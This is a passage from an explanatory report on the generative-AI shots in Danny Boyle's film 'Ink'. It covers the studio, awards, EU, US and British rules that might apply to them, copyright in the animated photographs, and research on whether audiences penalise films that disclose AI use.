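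Producers and effects companies first tell their contact at Netflix what they plan to do. What happens next depends on five conditions, which TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production* quotes in full:

- The results don't copy protected work.
- The AI tool doesn't store the production's material or train on it.
- The tool runs in a secure business environment where possible.
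- The generated material is temporary and won't be in the finished programme.
- AI doesn't replace performances or union-covered work without consent.

If a producer can confidently confirm all five, telling the contact may be enough. Otherwise the producer has to ask for advice and may need written approval. Netflix always requires written approval for AI material in the finished programme.

Under this guidance, everything Boyle described would have needed written approval, including the mice, which are a low-risk use in most other respects but appear in the finished film.

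Netflix also tells producers not to use prompts or images that reference the likenesses of public figures or dead people "without appropriate permissions", IBC reported, so the photographs would have needed permission. Netflix doesn't specify whose. For the Krays, it could be the photographer's, the family's or both.

Netflix also warns against generating anything that viewers could mistake for real events or statements. Its example is a fake news segment in which a real journalist delivers an invented statement, even if the segment only plays in the background. Thatcher's appearance in a dream doesn't closely resemble that example. The footage of the Krays is more similar, since it seems to be two photographs of the real gangsters made to look like old film, though they apparently don't speak.

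Netflix also asks producers to make sure that AI doesn't replace or materially affect the work that union-represented people, including crew members, typically do, without proper approvals or agreements. This is the only rule discussed here that might have helped the artist who would otherwise have made the mice, though it would not have helped much, since most effects artists have no union.

Netflix's guidance almost certainly didn't bind the production when somebody decided to use AI, because it was for people "producing content for Netflix" and Netflix didn't buy *Ink* until July 2026. But a distributor can attach conditions to a purchase. It normally makes the seller promise that the film infringes nobody's rights, and by 2026 it could easily have asked for a list of AI shots too. Without the purchase contract, outsiders can't tell whether Netflix asked for a list or knew about the AI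 when it bought the film.

If it did know, its purchase suggests it didn't consider the shots a serious problem. That would not be surprising, because the guidance calls generative AI a valuable creative aid and has very few outright bans.

### The Oscars

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, added a statement on generative AI to its eligibility rules in April 2025. According to the Academy's *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars* (2025), AI tools "neither help nor harm the chances of achieving a nomination". Voters were to consider how far a human was at the heart of the creative authorship. The statement advised voters on how to judge films and didn't make any film ineligible.

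The Academy's rules for the 2027 ceremony are firmer. *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026), released on 1 May, limits the acting awards to credited roles "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent" and requires screenplays to be human-authored. The Academy also reserves the right to ask for more information about how a film used generative AI.

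The 2026 rules also kept the earlier "neither help nor harm" principle, which The A.V. Club quoted. Binns and Thomas (2026) stress in *Most mainstream films already use AI* that the changes are not a ban on AI.

*Ink* should meet these rules easily. Its American cinema release on 11 December falls within the qualifying year. Human actors play Lamb, Murdoch and Davies, and nobody has suggested that anyone but Graham wrote the script, which he based on a play he finished years before ChatGPT existed. The acting rule could affect *Ink* only if someone entered the Thatcher performance for an award, and a performance lasting a few seconds in a dream will not be nominated. The rules don't specifically bar the mice or the photographs.

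The Academy doesn't seem to require film-makers to volunteer information about AI. It can ask, but it hasn't said whether it has asked about *Ink*.

One of the Academy's 2025 campaign rules might have affected the row. It bars public communications, including social media posts, from disparaging "the techniques used in or subject matter of any motion picture". The Academy can penalise members, film companies and people directly associated with an eligible film for breaking it. The rule is probably still in force, because the 2026 release lists only two substantive changes to the campaign rules, about moderators at screenings and contact details in emails to members. An Academy member who publicly attacked Boyle for using AI would therefore have taken a small risk. This may be one reason why so few well-known film-makers criticised him, though it doesn't explain why so few defended him. Most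 of them probably had simpler reasons not to criticise him, such as not having seen the film.

### The Golden Globes

The Golden Globes ask for much more information than the Oscars. The Golden Globes (2026) rules, last updated on 30 July, require every entry to describe any generative AI used anywhere in making the finished work. Entrants must also say whether they used AI to alter a credited performer's face or voice. An eligibility committee reviews the answers and can ask for more information.

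If Netflix or anyone else entered *Ink*, the entry should contain a full account of the AI shots, which the public discussion has lacked. It should cover the photographs and the mice, and Thatcher if the artists used generative AI for her. The rules don't require the committee to publish this account or show it to voters, so it may never become public.

A film that uses AI is still eligible for the Golden Globes as long as human creative direction, judgement and authorship "remain primary throughout the production process". "Ink" has 30 seconds of AI footage in 116 minutes, which is very unlikely to break that condition. The rules also expressly allow AI to support human work in categories such as directing and writing.

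The acting rules are stricter. They exclude performances that AI has substantially generated, and eligibility depends on how much of the expression, movement and voice came from the performer, as well as on screen time. They also exclude performances that use a performer's digital likeness without authorisation. That clause doesn't obviously protect Thatcher, because she was a politician, not a performer.

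In any case, the women who helped create the film's Thatcher could not have competed for a Globe. The Globes don't accept voice-only performances or roles in which the actor's face is hidden. According to Martin, the impersonator supplied a voice, and Thatcher's face presumably covered the stand-in's. Neither rule affects O'Connell or Pearce.

### BAFTA

The British Academy of Film and Television Arts (BAFTA) announced new wording on AI on 22 July 2026, after what BAFTA (2026) called an industry consultation. Its film awards honour "outstanding human achievement in originating, shaping and realising the final artistic outcome", whatever tools the film-makers used. If generative AI is relevant to judging the work, BAFTA may ask about its use and how much human creativity was involved.

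This is close to the Academy's approach, but BAFTA has no specific AI rule for acting or writing. Under the performance section of its rulebook for the 2027 awards, all individual performers are eligible, with a few exceptions. One exception is a performance whose dialogue has all been dubbed by another actor. If Thatcher's stand-in and impersonator were different people, the stand-in would be ineligible whether or not the production had used AI.

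The British release on 8 January 2027 falls within BAFTA's window, which runs until 19 February. The general clause on human achievement shouldn't be a problem for the film.

BAFTA's other powers are broader. It can suspend or revoke an entry if the entrant gave false information, or if a film is "proven to have used duplicitous and/or illegal methods". It can also act if some aspect of the production could bring BAFTA into disrepute. Nothing reported about *Ink* comes close to meeting these grounds. If a court found that the film had used a photograph without permission, BAFTA would have the power to act, but it probably wouldn't withdraw an entry over a licensing dispute about a few seconds of film.

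None of the three awards bodies has a rule that would make *Ink* ineligible on the known facts. Their questions about AI protect voters more than audiences, because the public has no right to see the answers.

### The festivals

Venice, Telluride and Toronto all showed *Ink*, and none seems to have had a published rule on generative AI in 2026 that barred the film or required it to carry a notice. Their entry forms or invitation letters may have included questions about AI, but those documents are not usually public.

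Festival programmers can decline any film they like, even if it breaks no rule. Venice had chosen *Ink* by the middle of July. Programmers often watch unfinished versions, without final effects or credits, so the people who picked the film may not have known about the AI. Toronto's organisers, by contrast, went ahead with their screening on 15 September, ten days after Boyle's interview was published.

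### The European Union's deepfake rule

The AI Act contains the only rule here aimed directly at audiences. Under Article 50, anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial, even if they didn't mean to deceive anyone. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic.

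The duty to disclose deepfakes began on 2 August 2026, one month before *Ink* opened in Venice. An EU regulation amending the Act came into force on 27 July and postponed several other deadlines, but the law firm Cobalt points out that the transparency duties still applied from 2 August. The part of Article 50 that requires companies that make AI tools to put a machine-readable mark in whatever their tools generate was delayed. Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, explains that companies with tools already on the market had until 2 December to comply. This delay did not apply to film-makers who used the tools, and the trade site Net Influencer confirms that the duty to disclose deepfakes had no such grace period.

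The Act also covers users outside the EU if their AI system's output is used there, so *Ink* isn't exempt for being a largely British and American production. A premiere in Italy would seem to count, as would the cinema releases that StudioCanal, a French company, plans elsewhere in Europe.

The definition fits the three uses to different degrees:

- **The Kray photographs** fit best. The twins were real, and a viewer could take the generated movement for authentic old film.
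- **Thatcher** fits less well. The shot resembles a real person, but it is part of a dream in a drama, and at least two critics thought it looked wrong. It's debatable whether it would "falsely appear" authentic to anyone.
- **The mice** probably don't count. They look like mice, but apparently not like any particular mice, and the film doesn't present them as a record of an actual infestation at The Sun.

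A lawyer for the film could argue that even the Krays fall outside the definition. The Act refers to "existing persons" and doesn't specify whether that includes the dead. Excluding them would be odd, since a fake speech by a recently dead president could do as much harm as one by a living president, but no court seems to have ruled on the question. The lawyer could also argue that audiences don't expect authenticity from a drama. That argument is weaker for *Ink* than for most dramas, because the film mixes in real archive footage.

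If the Krays do count, the film falls under a lighter duty for evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works. Its makers only have to disclose that such content exists, in an appropriate way that doesn't spoil the display or enjoyment of the work. They don't have to label the shot or identify which shots AI produced. A general line in the credits seems like the kind of disclosure the exception was meant to allow.

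Article 50 also says that people must get the information clearly, and no later than when they are first exposed to the content. A closing credit may come too late, because viewers have already seen the Krays move. On a strict reading, the notice should have appeared at the start of *Ink* or somewhere viewers would see beforehand, such as the cinema's web page for the film. On a looser reading, the whole film is the content, so a closing credit is in time. The strict reading fits the wording better, but the looser one fits how films normally give this kind of information, and few viewers would want a warning before every drama that contains a retouched picture.

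The European Commission published guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July, and a voluntary code of practice covers marking AI content, so a careful distributor had some help. An extra line in the opening titles would have removed most of the doubt and cost almost nothing.

It is also unclear who had to disclose the use of AI. The duty falls on whoever used the AI system under their own authority, which could be the effects company, the production company or both, depending on how they divided the work. Their contract would help settle this. The duty may or may not cover images that artists finished before 2 August and cinemas showed afterwards. Breaches of Article 50 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. However, no regulator appears to have taken an interest in *Ink*, and it would be an odd choice for a first case because its credits already mention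 AI.

### California and New York

Some American states give heirs control over a dead person's likeness, and California's law is the most relevant because Netflix is based there. A 2024 amendment, in effect since January 2025, covers digital replicas of the dead in films and other expressive works. Anyone who makes or distributes such a replica without the rights holder's consent can owe at least $10,000. The law protects people whose likeness had commercial value when they died, or gained it because they died, and the protection lasts for 70 years after death.

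On its own, this could worry the makers of *Ink*, because the Krays traded on their fame while they were in prison and their likenesses were probably worth something. But the law has broad exceptions. One covers portraying someone as themselves in a historical or biographical way, even with some fiction. It applies unless the film-makers intend to create, and do create, the false impression of an authentic recording in which the person took part. Another covers fleeting or incidental uses.

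The few seconds of Thatcher fit both exceptions well. The use of the Kray photographs also looks fleeting, and anyone suing over them as fake history would have to prove what the film-makers intended. Boyle's openness about animating "a couple of old photographs" would help the defence. No heirs could sue over the footage of the mice.

A 2002 ruling on Princess Diana's likeness is an even bigger obstacle to a claim. The trustees of her estate had sued the Franklin Mint, a company that sold Diana dolls, plates and jewellery, in a California court. A federal appeals court held that the law of the place where she had lived decided whether her likeness was protected after death. Britain, where she had lived, recognised no such right, so that claim failed. Thatcher and both Krays also lived in England. California amended its law to cover digital replicas long after the ruling, and a judge might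 treat a case about them differently, but the amendment doesn't obviously overturn the ruling.

New York's law on dead people's likenesses covers only those who were living in the state when they died. Its rule on digital replicas is designed for professional performers, and there are exceptions for historical and biographical works. The state strengthened its requirement for heirs' consent in December 2025, but that doesn't help the family of someone who died in London or Norwich.

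The families have little chance of winning an American case, partly because of where the people in the shots happened to live. If *Ink* had animated a Californian film star in the same way, the film's lawyers would have needed to rely on the exceptions.

### Britain has no general image right

British law doesn't give people, living or dead, general control over pictures of themselves. Living people can sometimes use other laws. The singer Rihanna, for instance, won a case against the clothing chain Topshop over a T-shirt printed with her photograph, because the courts found that customers would think she had approved it. That argument would fail for Thatcher's family, as no sensible viewer would think that she had endorsed *Ink*.

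Most other legal grounds for objecting to such footage end when the person shown dies. Nobody can libel the dead in English law, and British data protection law covers only living people. Relatives might have their own claim if a film defamed them or invaded their privacy, but showing a politician briefly in someone else's dream does neither.

British law on digital replicas could change. In a consultation that began in December 2024, the government asked whether people needed more protection against them, and performers' groups have pressed for a new right. The question was still under discussion in 2026, and no general image right seems to have become law by the time *Ink* opened. A future right might cover only living people, and Parliament would be unlikely to apply it to films already made.

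The rules differ elsewhere in Europe. For ten years after a person's death, Germany, for example, requires relatives' consent to publish that person's picture, with exceptions for figures from contemporary history. Even if no exception applied, this requirement would have ended in 2023 for Thatcher, who died in 2013, and long before that for the Krays.

Because Britain has no image right, the meaning of "appropriate permissions" in Netflix's guidance matters. The phrase could mean only the permissions that the law requires, which in Britain would not include the Kray family's. It could also include permission sought as a courtesy. The argument that relatives should have a say is a moral one, and British law gives them almost no way to insist on it.

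### Copyright in the photographs

The person in a photograph has few rights over it in Britain, but the copyright owner has strong ones. Copyright in a British photograph normally lasts for the photographer's lifetime plus 70 years, so a picture of the Krays taken in 1965 will be protected until at least the end of 2035, even if the photographer died that year. The owner could be the photographer, an heir, a newspaper or a picture agency, depending on who employed or commissioned the photographer.

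Showing a whole photograph in a commercial film generally requires a licence, even if the picture stays still. Animating it with AI involves more copying, because someone feeds the picture into an image-to-video model, possibly on another company's computers, and the resulting frames reproduce most of it in altered form. A licence to include the photograph in the film might not cover this. Some picture agencies now restrict the use of their images in AI tools, so the producers could have paid for a photograph and still have broken the licence terms by animating it.

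The photographer may also have moral rights, which are separate from ownership, including the right to object to a treatment of the picture that distorts it or harms the photographer's reputation. A portrait photographer might reasonably say that the stillness was essential and that a smirk added by software ruined the picture. However, such claims are fairly hard to win in British courts, and film-makers often ask photographers to waive the right. The right doesn't apply if the photographer died before August 1989.

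None of this means that *Ink* did anything wrong. Producers of a film like this usually employ people to clear archive material, and distributors usually insist on insurance against copyright claims, for which insurers want to see the licences. Most likely, the production licensed the photographs on terms that either allowed alteration or were vague about it. Nobody has published a licence that would show which, and no photographer or agency seems to have complained.

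Recreating Thatcher's face raises a different copyright problem. If the artists trained a face-replacement network on news pictures of her, they copied those pictures. British law allows copying for computer analysis without permission only for non-commercial research, which doesn't cover a feature film. Artists working in Britain would probably have needed licences for the pictures, unless the production already had the right to use them. In the United States, they could have argued that the copying was fair use. It is not known where they worked or which pictures they used.

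No one has mentioned a source photograph for the mice. Any copyright dispute over them would concern the model's training data, and the model's developers would be the most likely to face it.

Copyright registration could lead to another disclosure. Since 2023 the United States Copyright Office has told applicants to declare AI-generated material and exclude it from their claim, unless the amount is trivial. Registration is voluntary, especially for foreign works, but large film companies do it routinely. Thirty seconds of a two-hour film may or may not count as trivial. If the producers declare the AI shots, the public register might eventually contain a more detailed description of them than Boyle has given.

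### The rules compared

| Rule | What it requires | Does it apply? | What it means for *Ink* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix's guidance | Tell Netflix about AI; get written approval for finished shots | Probably not, as Netflix bought the film later. **The purchase contract could have added similar terms** | All three uses would have needed approval, and the Krays "appropriate permissions" too |
| Oscars | Human actors and writers; answer questions if asked | Yes, if entered | Eligible |
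| Golden Globes | Describe all generative AI in the entry | Yes, if entered | Eligible, but the committee should get a full account |
| BAFTA | Answer questions if asked | Yes, if entered | Eligible, unless the entry was false or the methods illegal |
| Venice, Telluride, Toronto | No published AI rule found | **Any private entry terms are unknown** | All three showed the film |
| EU AI Act | Tell audiences that the work contains deepfakes | Probably, for the Krays; arguably for Thatcher; probably not for the mice | The credit may be enough, but its timing is doubtful. **The effects contract would help show who was responsible** |
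| California | Heirs' consent for replicas of the dead, with exceptions | Probably not, as all three people lived in England | Little risk |
| New York | Heirs' consent for some uses of the dead | No, for the same reason | No effect |
| British likeness law | No general image right | Nothing to apply | The families have no clear claim |
| Copyright | A licence for the photographs, and probably for pictures used to train a face replacement | Yes for the Krays; possibly for Thatcher; no known source picture for the mice | **Depends on licences that nobody has published** |

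## Does admitted AI use harm a film?

Admitting to a small amount of AI probably loses a film some goodwill, but there is little sign that it does much more harm than that. In experiments, people often think a bit less of a picture or a social media post when they believe AI made it. Experiments on film pitches and video adverts found no difference, but were too small to rule out a modest one. *The Brutalist* went through a row over AI in January 2025 and won three Oscars in March. It is too early to judge the effect on *Ink*, which doesn't open in American cinemas until 11 December.

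### Same work, different label

In the usual experiment, researchers show everyone the same work but tell some people that AI made it. They tell the others that a person made it, or tell them nothing. They assign people to the groups at random, so a clear gap between the groups' ratings must come from the label.

Nobody seems to have published a test like this on a whole feature film. The research group Reality Bending has designed one with silent film clips, all made by human film-makers but labelled either "AI-generated" or "Human-generated". Viewers rate how beautiful, emotional and familiar each clip is. The group also wants to know whether people who work in the media react differently. Its description of the study gives the method but no results.

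In the closest completed experiment, *The reel deal?*, Crosby and McKenzie (2025) tested 500 people's reactions to pitches for films that don't exist. They presented some pitches as the work of AI, including the choice of director and cast, and found "no discernible bias" against them. That is mildly encouraging for film-makers, but a pitch is only about a paragraph long. Someone might happily read an AI's idea for a film and still dislike a generated face on a cinema screen.

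Adverts at least involve finished video. The research company MediaScience showed people the same video ad with one of four AI labels or with none, and no measure of the ad's performance fell, according to TV Technology's *Study*. ContentGrip's *AI disclosure labels show no downside in ad metrics, MediaScience study finds* gives the sample as 900 Americans and notes that MediaScience used its own AI video platform, so the company had something to gain from the result. The finding also may not apply to films, because few people feel let down when an advert turns out to be artificial.

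Researchers have found a penalty more often with art. In *Where does the bias begin?*, people rated the same artworks as slightly less interesting when a label credited AI, averaging 4.67 against 4.90. Giving people cues about what a picture meant raised their interest by 0.56, more than twice the drop from the AI label. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a 2025 review, describes a similar result for video art, which people found less moving when they believed AI had made it.

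The penalty is also small in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, which tested labels on AI images in social media posts. Labels lowered people's stated likelihood of "liking" a post by 0.17 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.09 in the other. The larger drop would move the average person from the 50th percentile to about the 43rd among people who saw no label.

### Why some experiments found nothing

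The experiments that found no penalty may simply have been too small to see one of this size. If each person gives one answer and the groups are equal, the smallest difference an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

d ≈ 2.8 × √(2 ÷ n)

where n is the number of people in each group and d is in standard deviations. If Crosby and McKenzie split their 500 people into two groups of 250, they could reliably detect a difference of about 0.25. MediaScience's 900 people, spread over five versions of the ad, make about 180 a group, and d rises to 0.30. Both figures are larger than the drops in "liking" on social media.

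*Know Your Author* (Todasco, 2026) has the same problem. Todasco gave 254 people a story of about 200 words. He told one group that a human wrote it, told another that AI wrote it, and told a third nothing about the author. The labels had no reliable effect on average evaluations, but with about 85 people in each group, he could easily have missed any difference smaller than about 0.43.

These null results make a very large penalty unlikely for pitches, ads and short stories, but they don't rule out a small one.

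At least one study found a larger effect. Researchers at Copenhagen Business School showed almost 700 people posts with different labels. Emotional engagement with emotional posts was about 46 percentage points lower when the label called them AI-generated, according to Sørensen's *AI labels reduce social media engagement*. For factual posts, the drop was about 27 points. One of the researchers, Michael Wessel, thinks people go on social media to connect with other people and react badly when the person seems to disappear.

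That explanation makes the 46 points a poor forecast for *Ink*. Readers expect a travel influencer's post about a sunset to come from someone who was there and felt something, but viewers don't expect that of a shot of a mouse in a newsroom. The finding still suggests that AI would do more damage in a film's most emotional scenes, which is a reason to be glad that Boyle used it for mice and not for the kidnapping.

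### Effort

People may mind AI partly because they think it means little effort went into the work. *Made with AI* (2025) combines data from TikTok with six experiments and finds that AI labels reduce engagement. The labels made the creator seem to have put in less effort, which weakened the one-sided bond that followers feel with a creator. Perceived quality and manipulation didn't explain the drop. Labels that signalled more effort did less harm. TLDR Marketing (2026), apparently summarising the same research, reports a loss of 7% to 8% of likes across more than 1.1 million TikTok posts.

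Two other experiments support part of this explanation. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Human-made vs. AI-generated*, tested labels on 618 people who watch short videos. An "AI-generated" label made people think the creator had worked less, but a "human-made" label made no difference compared with no label. People seem to assume that a person made a video unless they are told otherwise. Todasco's readers also thought the stories labelled "AI" had taken far less time to write, and those who inferred more effort tended to enjoy a story more. Yet his labels didn't reliably change average enjoyment, so believing that a story took less effort doesn't always make people enjoy it less.

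This could explain why Martin's complaint about cut corners sounds so personal. He seems to have expected more effort from Boyle. Viewers who don't follow film news probably have no such relationship with him, so for them 116 minutes of evident effort may easily outweigh half a minute that looks lazy.

The Decision Lab's *This Video Was Made by AI* describes an experiment with nearly 500 people in which disclosing AI use could increase engagement with short videos while lowering their perceived quality. Curiosity is a plausible reason for the increased engagement, since people may well want to see what others are complaining about.

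### Does the amount of AI matter?

The amount does seem to matter, which is good news for a film with 30 seconds of AI. The Copenhagen researchers also tested a third label, "AI-enhanced", for posts that a person had made and AI had improved:

| Type of post | Drop with "AI-enhanced" | Drop with "AI-generated" |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | About 24 points | About 46 points |
| Factual | About 13 points | About 27 points |

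The penalty for "AI-enhanced" is about half as large in both rows. Wessel interprets this to mean that people accept AI much more readily as a tool than as an author.

*Ink* as a whole is much closer to "enhanced", since people wrote, acted, filmed and edited nearly all of it, but the moving Krays alone are closer to "generated". A viewer could reasonably judge either one, and much of the argument over Boyle's phrase "VFX toolbox" depends on whether people are judging the film or the shot. The experiment also didn't test amounts as small as 0.4%. It would be a mistake to scale 46 points for a whole post down to a fifth of a point for *Ink*, because people may be reacting partly to the presence of any AI at all.

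The researchers also varied when people saw the label. For emotional posts labelled "AI-enhanced", showing the label afterwards reduced the drop by more than half, or about 13 points. The delay made no difference for posts labelled "AI-generated".

On this evidence, disclosing a small amount of AI use in the closing credits harms a film least. It also gives viewers the least chance to judge the images properly as they watch, so it may serve the film better than its paying audience. The delay only helps with viewers who don't already know about the AI, and anyone who read about Boyle's interview in September will watch *Ink* with the label in mind.

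### When there is no label

Most viewers will have to guess which shots are AI, and their guesses may depend on whether they like what they see. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyses an online test in which 11,123 people were asked to tell 26 AI pictures from 24 human ones and to name their favourite picture. The median score was 60%, where guessing would give 50%.

Among the 9,152 people who named a favourite picture and judged whether a human or AI had made it, 76.6% thought a human had. Other people thought so of the same pictures 54.6% of the time. The gap was about as large for AI favourites as for human ones. People may conclude that a person made a picture because they love it, or they may love it more because they believe a person made it, and the data can't fully separate these explanations.

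For *Ink*, this suggests that viewers tend not to notice good AI shots but suspect AI in ugly ones, whether or not AI made them. Critics mostly discuss the shots that failed, so their reviews will make the AI in a film look worse than it is. Reviewers seem to have said almost nothing about the mice, perhaps because they never wondered how the mice were made.

### What surveys can and can't say

In surveys, the public seems fairly relaxed about AI in general. According to Advanced Television, Hub Entertainment Research found in late 2025 that 49% of people thought generative AI would be good for society, up from 44% a year earlier. That was twice the share who thought it would be bad. Almost three-quarters had used generative AI tools that year.

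But someone can think AI is good for society because it may help doctors, and still not want it in a film about Fleet Street. Hub's results varied a lot by use. People were most keen on AI that helps them decide what to watch, such as better recommendations, which doesn't alter what appears on screen.

Poll results on AI in film probably depend heavily on how the question is worded. "Should films use AI to replace actors?" and "Should effects artists be allowed to use AI tools?" could get opposite results, yet both could be reported under the headline "What audiences think of AI in film". To measure reactions to *Ink*, pollsters would need to describe the film's actual uses of AI. They might ask whether people would be more, less or equally likely to watch a drama that used AI to animate two old photographs, and they would need a separate question about the mice.

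Even a well-worded survey measures only what people say, which can be far from what they choose. In the picture test, where nobody told respondents which pictures were AI-made, 47% of those most negative about AI art picked an AI picture as their favourite, compared with 60% of those most positive.

Boyle said that the opinion of 20-year-olds is what matters. A general poll can't measure that opinion without separate results for young adults, and there are decent reasons to expect either acceptance or objection. Young adults use AI tools constantly and may see nothing odd in a moving photograph, but they would also be the ones applying for the junior effects jobs that AI threatens. A film student and a casual viewer of the same age might disagree more than the casual viewer and a grandparent would. Even if most young people accepted the footage, that would only help distributors predict ticket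 sales. It wouldn't affect the strength of the objections about jobs and the dead.

### What happened to other films

Audiences for real films had to decide whether to buy a ticket, unlike participants in the experiments. Film Stories has collected 20 cases, with statements from the filmmakers. Some of the most useful comparisons are below, with *Ink* for reference.

| Film | What AI made or changed | How it came out | Reaction | What followed |
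|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Late Night with the Devil* (2024) | Three still images | Emerged around the time of release | Enough anger for the directors to issue a statement | A record opening for its American distributor |
| *The Brutalist* (2024) | Some sounds in Hungarian dialogue | The editor mentioned it in an interview | Outrage during the Oscar campaign | Three Oscars from ten nominations |
| *Emilia Pérez* (2024) | Parts of a singing voice | The sound mixer discussed it at Cannes | Some criticism, mostly lost among bigger rows | Two Oscars from 13 nominations |
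| *Alien: Romulus* (2024) | The face of a dead actor | The film-makers discussed it openly | Mixed, largely about how it looked | Revised shots for home release |
| Steven Soderbergh's John Lennon documentary (2026) | Dreamlike images | Soderbergh discussed it in interviews | Criticism | Too recent for the main awards |
| *The Hunt for Gollum* (due 2027) | Some de-ageing of actors | The director, Andy Serkis, discussed it in advance | Headlines | Not yet released |
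| *Ink* (2026) | Moving photographs, mice and probably Thatcher | Credits, then Boyle's interview | Critical articles and jeers | General release still to come |

*Late Night with the Devil* is the closest match for *Ink* in scale. It is a low-budget horror film in the form of a 1970s talk show, and the AI stills appear very briefly between parts of the programme. The directors, Cameron and Colin Cairnes, said they had experimented with AI for three images and then edited them further. They also stressed how hard their human designers had worked, which is a sensible response if people mainly object to a lack of effort. Some people called for a boycott online, but the film took about $2.8 million in its first American weekend, the best opening ever for its distributor, IFC Films. It might have taken $3 million without the row, but it clearly wasn't ruined.

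*The Brutalist* is the best evidence about awards, because the AI altered a performance that voters then had to judge. In January 2025, editor Dávid Jancsó revealed that he had used software from Respeecher to improve Adrien Brody and Felicity Jones's Hungarian. Director Brady Corbet replied that the performances were "completely their own" and that the software had only refined certain vowels and letters. Oscar voters had weeks to read about it before final voting in February, and they gave Brody the award for best actor, although Film Stories thought the uproar might have hurt the film's chances. The film also won for its cinematography and score.

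*The Brutalist* lost best picture to *Anora*, and nobody can show that AI played no part in that. But Brody won best actor, the award where voters could most obviously have punished the use of AI. Jones lost the supporting actress award to Zoe Saldaña of *Emilia Pérez*, a film that used the same company's software on another actress's singing. *Emilia Pérez* did worse than its 13 nominations had suggested it would, but old social media posts by its star, Karla Sofía Gascón, had already wrecked its campaign, so its results can't show whether voters penalized AI.

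*Alien: Romulus* gave an android the likeness of Ian Holm, who died in 2020, with his estate's permission. Reactions were mixed, and the filmmakers addressed the complaint about quality by quietly improving the effects shots for the home release. Boyle could in principle do the same with Thatcher before *Ink* reaches Netflix, but that would satisfy only the critics who objected to how she looked.

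The two newest cases are better evidence of openness about AI than of whether it harms a film. Soderbergh's documentary would be a good test of whether audiences accept generated images in non-fiction if the images are too strange to pass for archive film. Serkis told Variety that AI was valuable as long as it wasn't exploitative, didn't harm or defame anyone and didn't tell "mistruths". His conditions are broader than Boyle's, which include respect and actors' pay but not truth. It won't be clear until 2027 whether they help *The Hunt for Gollum* get an easier reception.

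### The films nobody argued about

A list of controversies over AI in film leaves out the films that used it without causing one. *Thor: Love and Thunder* (2022) used machine learning for a baby Thor, and hardly anyone noticed. For *Dune: Part Two* (2024), an effects company trained a model to find the actors' eyes so that it could tint them blue. The film won the Oscar for visual effects. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2022) used an AI tool to automate rotoscoping and "largely escaped scrutiny", according to Duke University, perhaps because it came out months before ChatGPT. It won seven Oscars, including best picture.

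These films show that using AI doesn't automatically affect a film's success. It has an effect only if somebody knows about it, minds it and tells other people. Most of the films used AI to alter or assist with images that people had filmed or built, so they aren't evidence that audiences would accept generated shots.

Film Stories quotes the effects artist David Stripinis, who said that "tons of people" use AI but can't admit it publicly, because the artists they still need would turn against them. If he is right, the films in the table are an unrepresentative sample, limited to those whose makers were candid or careless, or whose AI was visible enough to attract questions. Comparing films with and without AI would then put many secret users in the wrong group, making any real penalty look smaller than it is.

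*Run to the West*, promoted as South Korea's first fully AI-assisted feature, flopped with critics and at the box office, according to The A.V. Club's *You've already ingested AI-generated content, boasts Netflix exec*. Critics attacked the rest of the film as well as its visuals, so the AI label can't fully explain the failure. The film also has very little in common with *Ink*, a Danny Boyle drama with some AI footage of mice.

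### How unusual is "Ink"?

Using generative AI no longer makes a film unusual. Netflix told shareholders on 16 July 2026 that its productions had used generative AI on roughly 300 titles so far that year, mostly in post-production (Washenko, 2026, *Netflix says it's already used AI in 'roughly 300' titles this year*). Sung Q Lee, a production executive at Netflix, repeated the figure at the Busan film festival in October. The A.V. Club's report of his talk gives the period as "the past few years", but the letter to shareholders, which IBC quotes, gives it as 2026.

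The 300 almost certainly don't include *Ink*, since news of Netflix's purchase came out the day after the letter.

Netflix's figure of around 300 titles is hard to interpret. It counts titles that used AI "from concept and pre-visualization through post and delivery", according to Lang (2026), in *Netflix Says GenAI Was Used On Around 300 Titles In 2026*. A series whose designer generated one sketch of a kitchen could count the same as one with a generated battle. Nobody can turn the figure into a percentage without knowing how many titles Netflix worked on in those months. The company was also talking to investors, who like to hear about savings, so it had no reason to count conservatively.

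Some productions have used much more AI footage than Boyle did. Netflix's Ted Sarandos said that *The American Experiment*, a documentary series about the United States, contains 17 minutes of "AI-enhanced footage", which is 34 times as much as Boyle's 30 seconds. Sarandos said the footage took half the time and money of other methods, and Fortune's *Netflix made 17 minutes of a documentary twice as fast* (2026) also reported the time saving. The productions Netflix named used AI for crowds, historical battles and establishing shots.

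Martin Scorsese's case shows how limited a film's use of AI can be. He advises Black Forest Labs, which makes the image generator Flux, and he used Flux to plan his film *What Happens at Night*. In a promotional video, he generates pictures of what the film's small European town might look like. According to Blistein's *Absolute Cinema?*, his use appears to stop at storyboards, the pictures that map out shots before filming. If so, no generated images reach the screen, where they could mislead viewers or seem jarring to critics. An illustrator might still have lost some work. A Netflix production that did the same would presumably be counted among the 300.

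*Ink* used less AI than some productions and used it more visibly than others. Its openness about AI is probably rarer than its use of it. The A.V. Club noted that Lee didn't name the 300 titles, so most viewers can't find out whether they have watched one. Boyle disclosed the mice and got more criticism for them than most directors will get for AI use they kept quiet about. That gives other film-makers a reason to keep quiet too, as Piwoński feared.

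### The record of "Ink" so far

Some reviewers have clearly held the AI against *Ink*. The line under the headline of Martin's review calls it a "woebegone film, assisted by AI", and he found the Thatcher scene "deflating and distracting". Any effect is harder to see in the early reviews from Venice.

Zee's lower opinion of the film after the Toronto discussion is the nearest thing to an experiment. The pictures hadn't changed, so bad effects can't explain the drop. The cause might be the AI itself, Boyle's vague answer or the atmosphere in the room, but one viewer's reaction isn't enough to tell which.

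The Oscar and BAFTA nominations, due in early 2027, will provide more evidence. Voters have no formal reason to reject the film, since AI use on this scale doesn't make it ineligible. AI would be a weak explanation for O'Connell or Graham missing out, however tempting, because most good performances and scripts miss out every year. A nomination would be slightly more informative, because it would show that enough voters either didn't know about the AI or didn't hold it against the people who had nothing to do with it.

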